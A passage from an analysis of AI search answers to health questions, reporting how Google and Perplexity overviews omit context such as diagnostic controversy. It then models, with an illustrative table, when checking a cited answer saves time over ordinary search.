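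Some searches were about 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as controversial. When the search was just the condition's name, every answer mentioned the controversy. When the search asked for symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned it, even though the sources discussed it. A patient could read an accurate list of symptoms without learning that many doctors doubt the diagnosis.

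Other searches asked about complications of 28 medical procedures. For 4% of these searches, Google's answers gave figures on how rare the complications were, and Perplexity's did for 5%. Few answers mentioned any benefits of the procedure.

Strict grounding doesn't prevent this, because an answer can stick to its source and still omit part of it. For example, a Google answer about double mastectomy said that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. The source mentioned this reason but also made clear that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations.

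Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary search engine is currently the better choice for health questions, but they did not test one, so their evidence only partly supports this. They found that Google's overviews cited very different pages when asked why a procedure is safe and when asked why it is dangerous. The average overlap, measured as shared pages divided by all the pages cited in either answer, was 0.16, which for two lists of ten pages would mean about three in common. But part of this bias comes from the question, and a list of links wouldn't remove it, because an ordinary search for a procedure's dangers also tends to return pages about those dangers.

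The loss of context is a stronger argument for links, since a patient who opened the page on mastectomy would at least have the missing condition in front of them, though they might not understand it. Wong and colleagues reject giving patients only links in the long term, because many lack the time or medical knowledge to combine several technical sources. They would rather have systems infer why someone is asking and add the context a doctor would. This can be compatible with strict grounding if the retrieved documents contain that context, as they did for the disputed diagnoses. It also makes the answer longer, and someone who already knows the benefits of an operation may not want to read them again.

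### When the model saves time

A cited answer saves time if reading it and checking the claims that matter takes less time than searching and reading without it. The total time with the model is roughly

T = r + n × c + q × s

Here r is the time needed to ask the question, wait and read the answer, n is the number of claims that matter, and c is the time needed to check one of them. The time needed to do the whole task with a search engine is s, and q is the chance of having to do so anyway because the model declined or a check failed. The model saves time when T is less than s. (The formula slightly overstates the cost of refusals, which leave nothing to check.)

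The numbers in this table are illustrative. All times are in minutes.

| Task | Search alone (s) | Ask and read (r) | Claims checked (n) | Time per check (c) | Chance of searching anyway (q) | Total with model (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, with the passage beside the answer | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.5 |
| One fact, with a link to a long page | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
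| A company's rules, few refusals | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10% | 5 |
| A company's rules, many refusals | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 10 |
| Literature review, ten key claims | 60 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10% | 31 |
| Literature review, every claim | 60 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 10% | 61 |

For a single fact, a cited answer loses its advantage over a plain search engine if the reader has to hunt for the passage. For questions about a company's rules, it loses that advantage when six in ten questions end in a search anyway. In the literature review, the model saves almost half an hour if the reader checks ten claims, but nothing if the reader checks all 25. If the answer showed the exact passage and each check took half a minute, the total time with all 25 claims checked would fall to 23.5 minutes.

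The measured times in the car experiment give a similar result. The model saved 1.8 minutes per task, and each comparison depended on four measurements, the cargo space and length of two cars. Checking all four would take longer than the time saved if each check took more than 27 seconds. Checking only the surprising figure, the 4Runner's small cargo space, would have taken much less time and could have caught the error. But a reader needs some knowledge of the subject, or a reliable warning, to know which figure to check.

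Two studies of students also suggest that thorough checking uses up the time saved. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), students who used only GPT took about 19 minutes on academic problems, those who used only Google took 24, and those who used both took 30. In *Search in Transition* (2026), the corresponding times for English test questions were 24, 31 and 35 minutes. The students who used both tools were the most accurate in each study. If students chose their own method, the more careful ones may have used both, so the extra checking may not fully explain their accuracy.

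Most readers don't check the model's answers, which preserves the time saving but leads to more errors. Suppose one car comparison in ten is as hard for the model as the one with the 4Runner, and the model and the search engine are equally accurate on the rest. Over 100 comparisons, using the model without checking would save 180 minutes and lead to between four and five more wrong choices, or about 39 minutes saved for each extra mistake. That may be a good trade for someone choosing a film, but a business that buys the wrong delivery van will lose far more than 39 minutes.
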